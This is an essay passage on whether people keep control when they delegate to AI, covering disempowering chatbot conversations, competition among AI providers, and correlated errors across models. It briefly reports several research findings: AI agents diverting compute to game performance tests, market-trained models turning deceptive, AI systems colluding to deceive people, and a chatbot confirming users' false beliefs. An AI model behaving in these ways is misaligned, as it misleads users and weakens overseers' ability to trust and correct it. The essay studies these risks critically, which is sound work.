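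In the third experiment, some people earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and were told immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% among people without payment or feedback. So people can take back some control when they have a reason to and can see their mistakes, although even then they accepted most of the wrong answers. Few decisions come with such quick feedback, and a couple may not find out for twenty years whether their pension plan was good.

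These experiments may make people look more foolish than they are. The experimenters made the chatbot give wrong answers about half the time and did not warn the participants. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that it can be sensible to defer to a system that is usually right.

Feeling responsible for a decision may not help people step in when they need to. *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes research in which people said they accepted responsibility when operating a self-driving car. But the more they trusted the system, the less likely they were to stay alert enough to take over, and their sense of agency had no significant influence on whether they intended to.

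### Control in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They consider people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Suppose a town plans to clear a forest for a development. An AI system might convince a resident that the forest is only scrubland, pressure her into caring about it less than she really does, or write her a letter to the planners that doesn't express her view. She could still write her own letter, so people can be disempowered without losing any skill.

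Sharma and colleagues count losing a skill or deferring to someone as disempowering only if it leads people to false beliefs, values that aren't their own, or actions that don't fit their values.

A conversation rarely reveals what someone truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly counted conversations with the *potential* to disempower the user. The most common severe kind was the potential to distort someone's view of reality, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health, and less than 1% of those about software development.

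Some people realised what had happened after they sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted. They told Claude that it didn't sound like them and that they wished they had trusted their own instincts. But most of those who had acted on a false belief that Claude had confirmed, such as a conspiracy theory, never realised and went on believing it. They may well have felt more in control than before, because they thought they finally understood what was going on.

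In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user got a thumbs-up more often than average. Training an AI to earn such ratings may encourage answers that make people feel capable but leave them less capable.

The percentages are rough because another AI model classified the conversations. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels. Sharma and colleagues also couldn't see what people did after they closed the app, so they probably missed many cases of real harm.

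### What control requires

Chin and colleagues base their definition of control on people's goals rather than their feelings. They define it as the ability to set plausible goals that are "not a foregone conclusion" and to achieve them reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it will happen anyway. A lottery winner wasn't in control either, because they couldn't win reliably.

This definition doesn't require people to do the work themselves. A shepherd with a good dog controls the flock without directing each sheep. But Chin and colleagues set four requirements, which the following example illustrates. Suppose a couple in their forties, with two children, a mortgage and £25,000 in savings, ask an AI system for a financial plan and let it move money between their accounts.

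First, the couple must be able to set goals and change them. They ask how to retire with as much money as possible, and the AI's plan puts £700 a month into their pensions. Two years later, the wife's father falls ill, and she wants to work three days a week to look after him. If the AI can drop the old goal and plan for the new one, the couple still have this kind of control. But people in Britain generally can't take money out of a private pension before the age of 55, or 57 from 2028, so the payments they have already made are hard to undo. The AI could also have given them more control at the start by showing that one of them could afford to work part-time, which they had never considered.

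Second, the couple need a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting. The AI reads their bank records, decides how much they can save and makes the transfers. If it has no record of the £6,000 they owe a builder, it will treat that money as available to save. They don't have to carry out any of these steps themselves, but they do need a slower loop of their own to check that the first one is still doing what they want, perhaps by going through their accounts together twice a year.

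The third requirement, which comes from the cybernetician Ross Ashby, is a range of responses wide enough to match the variety of things that can go wrong. A plan that puts everything into pensions and five-year bonds may work perfectly in an ordinary year, but if the husband loses his job, the couple will need cash within weeks and won't have it. Chin and colleagues also distinguish what a system *can* do from what it *will* do. The AI may be able to pause the pension payments but never do so because of a setting the couple chose when they both had jobs.

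Fourth, the smaller goals must serve the larger ones. The couple want their family to be secure, and the AI tries to help by reducing their monthly spending. If it cancels their life insurance, they spend less but the family is less secure. The provider may have its own goal, such as selling funds that earn it a commission. Even two sensible goals can conflict, as when one app pays £300 off the mortgage after another has set that money aside to repair the car.

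The couple could approve every transfer with a tap and feel completely in charge, yet fail all four requirements. Their neighbours might not look at their own plan for months and still be in control, because the plan suits them, can withstand bad luck and is easy to change.

The framework helps find where control is failing, but it can't determine how much control is enough. Chin and colleagues let what counts as "plausible" and "reliable" depend on the context, so two people could agree on every fact about the couple and still disagree about whether the couple is in control.

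### How control moves to the provider

The couple could lose control to the provider without anyone deciding that they should. This may begin when the AI frames the problem. The couple ask about retirement, the AI offers three portfolios, and they compare them carefully and choose one. They have made a real decision, but only about investments, and they most needed to discuss how they wanted to spend the next ten years. People often invite this loss of control. Sharma and colleagues found that in conversations where people left important actions to Claude, most asked to be told what to do and accepted the answer, though some pushed back.

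After a few years, the couple may no longer be able to judge the plan. The experiments on skill suggest that people learn little when an AI just gives them answers. The couple can ask for an explanation, but it may make them trust the plan more without helping them check it. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) discusses the "chain of thought" that some AI systems display, a series of written steps leading to an answer. Writing out these steps can improve the answer, but they don't always reflect how the system reached it, and users often see only a summary.

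Lack and colleagues argue that such text makes an AI system look like a careful thinker, which makes leaving a decision to it seem reasonable. For people to defer, they say, people must also believe that the system knows better than they do. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, and Lack and colleagues accept that relying on AI is reasonable when users understand what it can and can't do. A researcher who asks for summaries of articles she has chosen can check them against the originals, but the couple can't check their pension forecast this way.

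Finally, it becomes hard to stop. By now the AI has ten years of the couple's records, they have stopped seeing their accountant, and neither of them remembers why the money is where it is. Companies can end up in a similar position. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, reported in 2024 that AI assistants were handling two-thirds of its customer service chats, and it reduced its workforce. As Chin and colleagues recount, it later admitted that it had gone too far and began hiring again. Klarna could do this because there were still people to hire. The couple could find another accountant too, but they would have to pay one to work out what the AI had been doing.

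This can happen without the provider planning it, simply because its service is convenient. But if the provider later raises its fees or starts to favour its own funds, the couple may not notice, and they will find it hard to leave if they do. A competing provider could help with both problems if it were independent enough.

### When delegation increases control

Suppose that before they had the AI, the couple had meant to save every month for ten years and had never got round to it. They knew what they earned and had decided what to save, so only the acting part of their loop was broken. An automatic transfer fixes that part. By delegating, they give up control over each transfer but gain control over whether they can retire. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci describes a related "control paradox", in which more control in one area tends to mean less in another.

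AI can also give people more ways to respond to a problem. Chin and colleagues mention that people who can't program can now get a program written. A shopkeeper who used to wait weeks for a developer might be able to fix her own stock list in an afternoon.

AI can also help people judge other providers. Koh, a parent in Singapore whom Beacock and colleagues interviewed, knew nothing about autism support when their son needed it. After using AI to learn which questions to ask, Koh could test whether clinicians were as expert as they seemed, and no longer felt "out of control". Koh may well have had more control in fact, too, because a parent who can ask a specialist better questions has more influence over a child's care.

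People also delegated to powerful experts long before AI. A doctor controls access to medicines and shapes what patients believe about their health, and Sharma and colleagues count this as potential for disempowerment. Medicine has dealt with this partly by training doctors in ethics and respecting patients' choices, rather than expecting patients to treat themselves. Users of AI might likewise gain more from rules about what providers owe them than from doing all the work themselves.

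### From households to societies

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the worry about control to whole societies, without assuming that an AI system will ever seize power. It starts from the observation that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so people can put pressure on these institutions, for example by going on strike.

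As AI takes over more of this work, institutions will need people less and so have less reason to serve them. Each step may look sensible at the time. A company that replaces its staff with cheaper AI can undercut one that keeps them, and a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies can more easily neglect its citizens. The changes can also reinforce one another, because rich companies can lobby for laws that make them richer. Kulveit and colleagues fear that people could eventually be "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". They propose measuring how much influence people have lost, limiting AI's influence and strengthening people's.

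Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggest that this might begin with people who work with AI competing against people who work without it, before AI systems compete with people directly. If those who use AI win because they are faster, but mostly pass on the AI's judgements, a growing share of important work might not reflect what any of the people involved value.

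Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, argues that people could lose their autonomy even to an AI that always acted in their best interests. He compares this to a conservatorship, in which a guardian makes decisions for someone who can't make good ones alone. As AI improved, people who insisted on deciding for themselves would get worse results, so they would gradually stop, and institutions would come to prefer the AI's decisions. Krook thinks no benefit could make up for this loss of autonomy. He points out that American slave owners defended slavery by claiming that their slaves were happy, and replies that people deprived of their freedom cannot be truly happy.

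The couple in this future might lack control even if their plan worked perfectly, because they no longer set its goals. But Krook assumes that it would become irrational for people to make their own decisions. That is plausible when they are choosing between two mortgages, but less so when they are deciding whether to have a third child, because the right answer then depends largely on what they want.

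One objection to *Gradual Disempowerment* is that people can delegate a great deal to AI without giving up power permanently. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people may keep the right to decide, the ability to replace the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. A country could let AI run its tax office and still vote to stop. Anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment therefore has to explain how these safeguards would fail. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues explain that citizens might keep the right to vote but lose the economic importance that makes governments listen to them. It remains uncertain how much governments listen for that reason.

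Oil-rich countries provide a rough comparison. Many governments that get most of their money from oil are autocratic, which fits the idea that rulers tend to ignore citizens whose taxes they don't need. Norway has enormous oil wealth but is still a democracy, perhaps because it was one before it found oil. This suggests good institutions can survive when a government could raise money without taxing its citizens, although Norway still needs its people to work.

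### The dispute over superintelligent AI

In November 2026, the leaders of several AI companies argued in public about whether people should ever hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026) that some Anthropic employees think humanity will do so, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, both argued for keeping humans in charge. Neither named Anthropic, which competes with both companies.

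Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. According to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

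Amodei's distinction works well for self-driving cars. The passenger still sets the goal by choosing where to go, but leaves the sensing, deciding and acting to the car, including life-critical decisions throughout the journey.

The distinction is harder to apply to government, because much of governing consists of tasks. Chin and colleagues describe how the Netherlands used AI between 2013 and 2019 to flag benefit applicants as high-risk. The system discriminated against certain groups, and the scandal that followed involved thousands of families whom the authorities had wrongly accused of fraud. The AI's task was only to pick out suspicious cases, but it was also part of how the state governed those families.

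Wang and Altman's principle also has a difficulty, since a person can be in charge in name only. A minister who signs every AI recommendation because nobody in the ministry can assess it has no more control than the couple who tap to approve each transfer. Albania has appointed a chatbot called Diella as a minister, at least on paper. If Albanian officials can check what Diella recommends and overrule it, they may have more control than the human minister who signs everything.

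## Do competing AI providers keep the user in control?

The couple whose AI system runs their savings would have less to fear from a bad plan if they could turn to a second provider. They could compare the two plans and ask why they differ, and they could move their money. The first provider would also have a reason to serve them well, because it would know they might leave.

The couple can gain from comparing plans only if they understand enough to tell which is better. They can leave if they merely suspect that something is wrong and are willing to put up with the trouble of switching providers. Even if they do neither, the threat of losing customers can protect them if enough other customers are watchful, just as shoppers who never check prices benefit from those who do.

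The economist Albert Hirschman warned in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that when customers can leave ("exit"), their complaints ("voice") can weaken. Nigeria's railways kept performing badly despite competition from lorries. Hirschman suggested that the customers who would have complained loudest were the first to switch, while the state covered the railways' losses. He also pointed out that rival firms with the same fault can keep swapping unhappy customers without any of them losing enough business to be forced to fix it.

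Customers of a dominant firm may still have some voice, meaning they can complain instead of leaving. *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty* (Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman, 2017) develops a model in which voice is more likely in concentrated markets, and tests it on tweets to major American airlines. Customers tweeted more when service got worse, especially where the airline ran a large share of the flights. But bad financial advice from an AI is much harder to notice than a late flight.

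*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) made an early case for competition between AI systems. It describes advanced AI as a large collection of services that each do a limited task. Engineers already compare several proposals for a complex system and ask independent reviewers to look for flaws. Drexler argued that AI services could propose and review solutions in the same way, however capable they became. This only works if the services are independent. Some writers on AI expected very capable systems to end up with the same knowledge and similar aims, which would leave little benefit in consulting more than one.

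### When rival interests cancel out

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) proves that competition between AI providers can help users even when every provider is biased, as long as the biases differ in the right way. In its example, a doctor consults several AI systems about treatment. Each system favours better treatments, but also favours its sponsor's drugs. No system shares the doctor's aims, but if every relevant drug company sponsors one, the favouritism cancels out.

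Their condition compares how much the user and the providers value each outcome. Let *u*(*a*, *y*) be the value to the user of taking action *a* when the facts are *y*, and let *U*₁, *U*₂ and so on up to *U*ₖ be the values that the *k* providers put on the same outcome. All values lie between 0 and 1. The condition holds if there are weights *w*₁ to *w*ₖ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant *c*, such that for every action and every possible state of the facts

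|*w*₁*U*₁(*a*, *y*) + *w*₂*U*₂(*a*, *y*) + … + *w*ₖ*U*ₖ(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *u*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ *ε*

In words, some weighted mix of the providers' aims, moved up or down by a fixed amount, is always within *ε* of the user's aims. The smaller *ε* is, the more closely the mix matches those aims.

Suppose drug A is worth 0.6 to a patient and drug B is worth 0.4, but she doesn't know which suits her better. Provider 1 earns money from drug A and adds 0.3 to its value. Provider 2 adds 0.3 to drug B.

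| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the patient | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Value to provider 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Value to provider 2 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Average of the providers | 0.75 | 0.55 |

Provider 2 would rather she took B, which is worse for her. But the average of the two providers' values is higher for A, and subtracting 0.15 from both averages gives exactly 0.6 and 0.4, so the condition holds with *ε* equal to zero. Because the providers compete, the patient doesn't need to know the weights or work out the average.

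Suppose the patient is getting worse advice than a provider with exactly her aims would give. Any provider could win her over by offering that ideal advice, so if none does, each must like the present outcome at least as much as the ideal one. The present outcome must then also score at least as high as the ideal one on any weighted mix of their aims. But one such mix matches the patient's aims, so she can't be worse off than with the ideal advice, which contradicts the assumption. In the example, if she were about to take B, provider 1 would gain by telling her the truth.

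From this reasoning, Collina and colleagues derive three results about Nash equilibria, situations in which no provider could do better by changing its own AI system while the others kept theirs.

In the simplest result, the patient talks to every provider before deciding. If a provider that shared her aims could lead her to the best choice given everything she and the AI systems know, she does almost as well with the biased providers, losing at most 2*ε*.

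A second result covers cases where even an ideal provider could give the patient only a rough idea of how good each option is. She has to commit to reporting her honest estimate of every option in each round of conversation. At the end she chooses partly at random, favouring the options that look better. The result also assumes that her information and the AI's overlap, so that having one makes the other less useful. This might hold if both have seen blurred versions of the same scan, but it might not if only she knows her symptoms and only the AI knows what they mean.

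The proof guarantees this result only after a very long conversation. With two drugs, its formulas require more than a hundred trillion rounds to guarantee, with 95% probability, that the patient's estimates are within 0.1 of the truth. This is a worst case, and real conversations might reach that accuracy much sooner, but the proof doesn't show that they would.

The last result is closest to how people buy services. The patient, or her employer, tries out all the providers, picks the one that serves her best on average and then uses only that one. She again loses at most 2*ε*, provided she picks correctly, and the result needs no assumption about who knows what.

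### Do real AI systems meet the condition?

Collina and colleagues looked for suitable mixes in several datasets. In one experiment, a language model scored 1,000 moral scenarios in the role of an ordinary person. The researchers then had the prompt reworded 100 times to create slightly different "providers". The best weighted mix of all 100 had about 52% less error than the best single provider. With film ratings by real people, the best mix with weights adding up to 1 had about 71% less error. A plain average did badly, and for films it was worse than the best single provider.

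Another experiment compared individual Americans' answers to opinion polls with those of nine language models. Again, a mix of models could usually match a person better than any single model. In simulations of small markets with up to six providers, the user always did at least as well as the theory predicted, and in most cases much of the gain came from adding a second provider.

These experiments support the idea that a mix of providers can be closer to a person than any single provider is. They provide little evidence about commercial bias, because the 100 providers were the same model with different instructions and none had anything to sell.

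Collina and colleagues also consider providers that all honestly try to match the user's aims but miss at random. The misses then tend to average out, but this can take many providers. For two drugs and ten possible medical conditions, their formula gives 335 as the number needed to be 95% sure of a mix within 0.1 of the patient's aims, though fewer might be enough in practice. The calculation assumes that providers miss independently, but AI systems may share many of their errors.

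### Interests that all providers share

In a variation of the drug example, neither provider cares who makes the drug, but patients on drug B keep returning for new prescriptions, and both providers earn money from every visit. Each provider therefore adds 0.3 to the value of drug B and nothing to the value of A, so both now value A at 0.6 and B at 0.7.

Every weighted mix of these values is also 0.6 for A and 0.7 for B. Adding a constant changes both numbers equally, so B always ranks first. Subtracting 0.15 gives the closest match to the patient's aims and leaves an *ε* of 0.15. The theory then guarantees only that she loses at most 0.3 from the 0.6 she could have had. B is worth 0.4 to her, so she could take the wrong drug every time without breaking the guarantee.

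Collina and colleagues do not discuss this case, which is inferred from their condition. It suggests that, in general, competition can cancel interests on which providers differ but not one they all share, such as keeping users dependent. Ten more providers that earned money from return visits would make no difference, but an insurer that had to pay for those visits might, because its aims would give drug A extra value. If they added 0.3, an equal mix of the insurer's aims and either provider's would put A first again.

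In the model, providers care only about which drug the patient takes and gain nothing from being chosen. Real companies do gain from being chosen, so one that wants customers more than return visits might recommend drug A to attract patients from its rival. Competition could help if patients can tell that the advice is better, but it may make things worse if they mainly notice whether the advice is pleasant.

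Competition may not keep users in control, since users tended to like the potentially disempowering conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied. Drexler had predicted that when developers compete for demand, the advice that appeals most will often be harmful, much as false news stories often attract the most attention. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) describes experiments in which training language models to succeed in a market made them misaligned. The incentives included making sales pitches more persuasive, winning votes and getting more engagement on social media. The harm from any deception usually falls on the public, so a company may gain nothing by avoiding it.

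Drexler suggested a way to build an adviser that has no incentive to manipulate anyone. Developers could judge each piece of advice by how well things would turn out if the client followed it, and ignore how likely the client was to follow it. An adviser trained this way would not be rewarded for exaggerating. But Drexler also expected that, without counter-pressure, the market would often favour advisers that exaggerated.

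A risk that falls on everyone can also weaken market discipline. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms whose AI agents use some of their computing power for an unauthorised task, such as gaming a performance test. The agents' objectives include both the firm's profit and their test score. If they leave little computing power for useful work, firms need less labour and wages fall. Each remaining unit of computing power used for that work then brings in more profit, which gives the agents an incentive to shift computing power back to it.

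But Pinter also assumes that as agents divert more computing power, a disaster becomes more likely, one that would destroy part of every firm's income but leave the test scores unchanged. As the risk rises, honest work becomes less rewarding compared with gaming the test, so the agents may divert even more. An economy could therefore settle into a state with either little diversion or a lot. Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible numbers, and their central estimates implied a single outcome with fairly little diversion. This is only mildly reassuring, because nobody measured the agents' actual preferences.

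### Collusion and the trouble with judging providers

In a Nash equilibrium, each provider acts alone. Providers that act together could do things the theory rules out, though not all of these would hurt the user. In the first drug example, drug A is worth 1.5 to the two providers combined and drug B only 1.1, so together they would have no reason to push drug B, the worse drug. An agreement is more dangerous when it concerns something both providers want, such as higher fees.

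Drexler listed conditions that make collusion easier, including few actors, similar histories and aims, and repeated decisions that everyone can observe. He was writing about very capable AI systems that might conspire to deceive people, but the same conditions help companies keep prices high. A small group of AI companies that publish their prices and release new models every few months meets these conditions fairly well. They don't need an agreement if each can see that cutting its price would only lead the others to cut theirs.

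Collusion between the AI systems themselves looks easier to prevent. Drexler argued that it tends to collapse if even one critic refuses to join in, and that people can make it less likely to succeed by using varied systems and giving each only the information it needs. A patient can do something similar by showing one chatbot's recommendation to another and asking what is wrong with it, without saying where it came from. Collina and colleagues list asking rival systems for criticism as one strategy a user might adopt.

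The user still has to judge the criticism. Collina and colleagues assume that she draws correct conclusions from what she learns and uses every AI system as well as possible. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic, and so is their assumption that providers reach an equilibrium, which can be extremely hard to compute. Shaw and Nave's participants often missed wrong answers that they could have caught with a minute of arithmetic.

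Some services are much easier to judge than others. A programmer who uses AI systems fifty times a day soon learns which ones write code that works. The woman with the bad knee has one knee to treat and will never see how the other treatment would have turned out. She could rely on someone with more cases, such as a hospital that tests several AI systems on the records of thousands of earlier patients. The hospital's choice would protect her without her having to learn orthopaedics. But she would depend on the hospital to test for what matters to her, which may be getting back to work rather than how the joint looks on a scan.

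A test is also useful only if the provider keeps offering what the hospital tested. In the theory, providers commit to a system before anyone chooses. Collina and colleagues defend this by pointing out that training a model is expensive and its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, stay fixed afterwards. But a company can change a chatbot's instructions or replace the model behind it overnight. Collina and colleagues expect that as AI agents remember more and adapt over time, theories that don't assume commitment may fit them better.

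### A choice of masters

Suppose the market passes all these tests and the couple can choose among six excellent providers. Under the political philosopher Philip Pettit's theory of freedom, they might still not be free. His *Republicanism* (1997) defines freedom as the absence of domination. People are dominated if someone else has the power to interfere in their choices at will, even if that person never uses it. A slave with a kind master is not free, because the master could stop being kind at any time.

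By the same reasoning, a slave who could pick a new master every year would still be a slave. If each of the six providers can change the couple's plan, raise its fees or close their account without giving a reason, switching providers only changes whose mercy the couple depend on. They may reliably reach their goals for years, but on Pettit's account they are still dominated if that reliability depends on the provider's goodwill.

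The political theorist Robert Taylor thinks competition answers most of this objection. In *Market Freedom as Antipower* (2013), he argues that people who share Pettit's idea of freedom should celebrate competitive markets, not merely put up with them. A slave-owner has power because the slave cannot leave. Everyone depends on bakers, but no particular baker has that power over customers, because they can go to the baker next door if he insults them or doubles the price of bread.

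In a later chapter, Taylor argues that even Pettit's theory is friendlier to markets than most readers have believed. It condemns monopoly, which exposes customers and employees to arbitrary power. Pettit has indeed written that workers in a well-functioning labour market would not be at any employer's mercy, since they could find work elsewhere.

The comparison with bakers depends on customers being able to taste whether bread is good, switch bakers without losing anything, and bake their own if every baker in town becomes unreasonable. The couple can't easily judge a pension plan, and moving ten years of records takes effort. If all six providers reserve the right to close accounts without explanation, switching doesn't reduce the couple's risk of losing their account that way.

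It also matters whether people can leave a provider without switching to another, just as a wife can divorce without marrying someone else. In *Exit Left*, Taylor argues that governments should strengthen competition and give people the means to leave dominating relationships in marriage, work and housing. Applied to AI, this might mean that governments pay for a few hours with a human accountant for people who want to stop using an automated plan. A law requiring providers to give notice and reasons before closing an account would also help, and it would protect even customers who stay.

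Being able to leave a provider protects users well against one company behaving badly on a whim. It protects them less against terms that every company imposes, for much the same reason that competition does not cancel a bias that every provider shares.

### The market in late 2026

The strongest publicly available AI models come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Other large companies, including Meta, Amazon and xAI, also make models. Users therefore have enough providers to compare answers, and about as many as Collina and colleagues used in their simulations. But there are far fewer than the hundreds their formula might require if companies were only trying to average out random mistakes.

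Some competing AI companies also have financial ties to each other. Google competes with Anthropic but has invested billions of dollars in it and rents it computing power. Google therefore loses less when a customer leaves Gemini for Anthropic's Claude than when one leaves for a company in which Google has no stake. Amazon has also invested billions in Anthropic. These ties slightly weaken the pressure customers can exert by threatening to leave, though they don't prove that the companies collude.

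Many people never choose a model and simply use whatever comes with their phone, their bank's app or their employer's software. *Market Games for Generative Models* (2026) describes a three-layer market in which platforms stand between the companies that make models and the people who use them. A customer who switches to another company's app may still be using the same model, in which case she doesn't get a second opinion.

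How hard it is to switch depends on how much of a problem people have handed over. Someone who wants a quiz on French verbs can try another chatbot in seconds. The couple would have to move their records, reconnect their accounts and explain again why they keep £6,000 aside for a builder. European and British data protection law lets people transfer much of the data they have given a company to a new provider, but generally not what the company has inferred about them. If the current provider's AI has learned that the husband panics when share prices fall, the new provider will have to work that out again.

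Other industries have made switching easier. British bank customers can use a service that moves their salary and regular payments to a new bank within seven working days. An AI provider would have to hand over information that is less structured than a list of payments, including the customer's goals, the advice so far and the reasons for it. The couple could keep a short written record of these, which would make it easier to leave and help them check the plan even if they stayed.

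Models that anyone can download, often called open-weight models, give users another way to avoid depending on one provider. The best of them are Chinese and some months behind the strongest American models. Someone who has downloaded a model can keep using it even if its maker raises prices, changes direction or goes bankrupt. The maker can't alter that copy either, so a hospital can keep using the exact version it tested. The largest models need expensive computers, but users can hire a hosting company to run one, and switch companies without changing models.

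A model a few months out of date is probably good enough to check a household budget, so its existence limits what other providers can charge for that task. It gives less protection to someone who needs the best system to diagnose a rare disease. Downloading a model also doesn't remove any bias its maker trained into it, so a model that recommends the maker's products will still do so on a private computer.

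Downloadable models also raise a theoretical difficulty. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the earlier theory to many users who want different things. If providers can treat each user differently, and a version of the original condition holds for each user separately, then under competition every user does nearly as well as they would with a provider that shared their aims and knew whatever all the providers know.

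The same condition is not enough if a provider has to offer everyone the same model, as it does with a downloadable one. Collina and colleagues construct a market in which users learn nothing useful from any model. A provider may hold back information because it dislikes what some users would do with it, and everyone else then goes without it too. A drug company might keep its model vague about side effects because some patients would switch to a rival's drug. A stricter condition, that each relevant provider's aims are a mix of its users' aims, can restore the guarantee under some further assumptions. In opinion-poll data, real models fitted this condition with errors about 40% larger than for the original one.

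This result shows that such a failure is possible, but not that it is common, and it leaves out prices, privacy and the risk that a provider will change its model. It does suggest that the couple would lose something by switching providers, because the memory that lets a provider fit its advice to their lives also makes that provider harder to leave. They could avoid part of this problem by keeping the memory on their own computer and sharing it with whichever model they use.

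## Do different AI systems make different mistakes?

A couple who switch to another provider, or ask it to check their plan, gain only if the second system gets right what the first got wrong. Similarly, suppose the woman with the bad knee has a rare bone disease that looks like ordinary wear on a scan, and a chatbot misses it and recommends surgery. A second chatbot could save her from a pointless operation if it spotted the disease. If it also missed the disease, the matching recommendation could harm her by giving her less reason to ask anyone else.

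Premise 5 of the second argument is that AI providers are not independent enough of one another. Rival companies' interests may partly cancel out, but their systems can still share errors. Monoculture is when many decisions depend on the same system, or on systems that fail in the same way. The word comes from farming, where a region that plants only one crop can lose its whole harvest to a single disease.

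### What a second opinion is worth

The correlation between two advisers' errors, *r*, measures how closely those errors move together. It is 0 if one adviser's errors give no clue to the other's, and 1 if they always rise and fall together. If *n* equally accurate advisers have errors with an average correlation of *r*, their opinions are worth this many independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

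The formula comes from averaging the advisers' estimates. If their errors are independent, one adviser's high guess partly cancels another's low guess, so averaging divides the variance (roughly, the average squared error) by *n*. Correlated advisers tend to err in the same direction, so their errors cancel less and averaging divides the variance only by the smaller number given by the formula.

Suppose three chatbots estimate how many weeks the woman will be off work after surgery, and each is typically wrong by four weeks. If *r* is 0.2, the three estimates are equivalent to about 2.1 independent ones, and their average is typically wrong by 2.7 weeks. If *r* is 0.77, they are equivalent to only 1.2, and the average is still typically wrong by 3.7 weeks. Asking more chatbots hardly helps in that case, because any number of estimates is equivalent to at most 1/*r*, or about 1.3, independent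 ones.

Asking a different model is still better than asking the same one again. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports tests of 15 small models on rough numerical estimates. The errors of two different models had a correlation of 0.59, so thirty answers from different models would be as informative as 1.65 independent answers. Errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, so thirty answers from one model would be as informative as about 1.1 independent answers.

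### Agreeing on the wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. In one public set of results, covering 71 models and about 14,000 four-option questions, the two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had picked at random among the three wrong answers, they would have matched a third of the time. In a second set, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

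Models gave the same wrong answer more often when they came from the same company or shared an underlying design. More accurate models also matched more often, even across companies and designs. This is a problem for anyone who wants a second opinion, since people naturally turn to the best systems available. In one extreme case, a Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on more than 99.8% of the questions they both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two, so a customer could have consulted both expecting independent opinions and received practically the same one.

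Even very different systems might give the same wrong answer if that answer is tempting, like ten cents in the bat-and-ball puzzle, so matching wrong answers don't always mean that two systems are alike.

Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to mark the others'. Wrong answers that matched the marker's own counted as right, so weaker models got marks that were too high, especially models from the same company as the marker. Similarly, when a patient asks one chatbot to criticise another's recommendation, the second may share the first's mistake and fail to catch it.

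### Forecasts that share an outcome

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, which makes the three forecasts worth about 1.2 independent ones. Spiro concluded that the three models are in effect "a single oracle with noise". Earlier research cited in the paper puts the typical correlation between human forecasters' errors at 0.1 to 0.3.

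These models are several generations old, and newer ones may differ. Spiro's definition of an error also raises the correlation by itself. An error is the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so both errors in a pair contain the same outcome.

The effect can be large. Suppose two people independently choose forecasts at random, anywhere from 0 to 100%, without reading the questions, and half of the events happen. The outcomes then have a variance of 1/4 and each person's forecasts have a variance of 1/12, so the correlation between their errors is 1/4 divided by (1/4 + 1/12), or 0.75. By Spiro's measure, these unrelated forecasts look almost as alike as those of the three models.

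A figure of 0.77 therefore can't show that the models go wrong in the same way, and it is comparable with the human range only if researchers calculated both by the same method. It does accurately reflect how little a user gains by averaging the three forecasts, but much of the remaining error may come from chance events that no adviser could have foreseen.

Spiro's better evidence is that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The formula ignores this shared bias because a correlation only measures how errors vary around their average. Consulting all three models would not remove the bias.

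Spiro also looked for signs that people had picked up the models' errors. On 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release, Metaculus users' forecasts did not shift detectably towards the models' views, after Spiro allowed for everyone moving closer to the truth. But the test had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting an effect of the size Spiro estimated. Metaculus users are also unusually good forecasters, so they may be less likely than most people to copy a chatbot.

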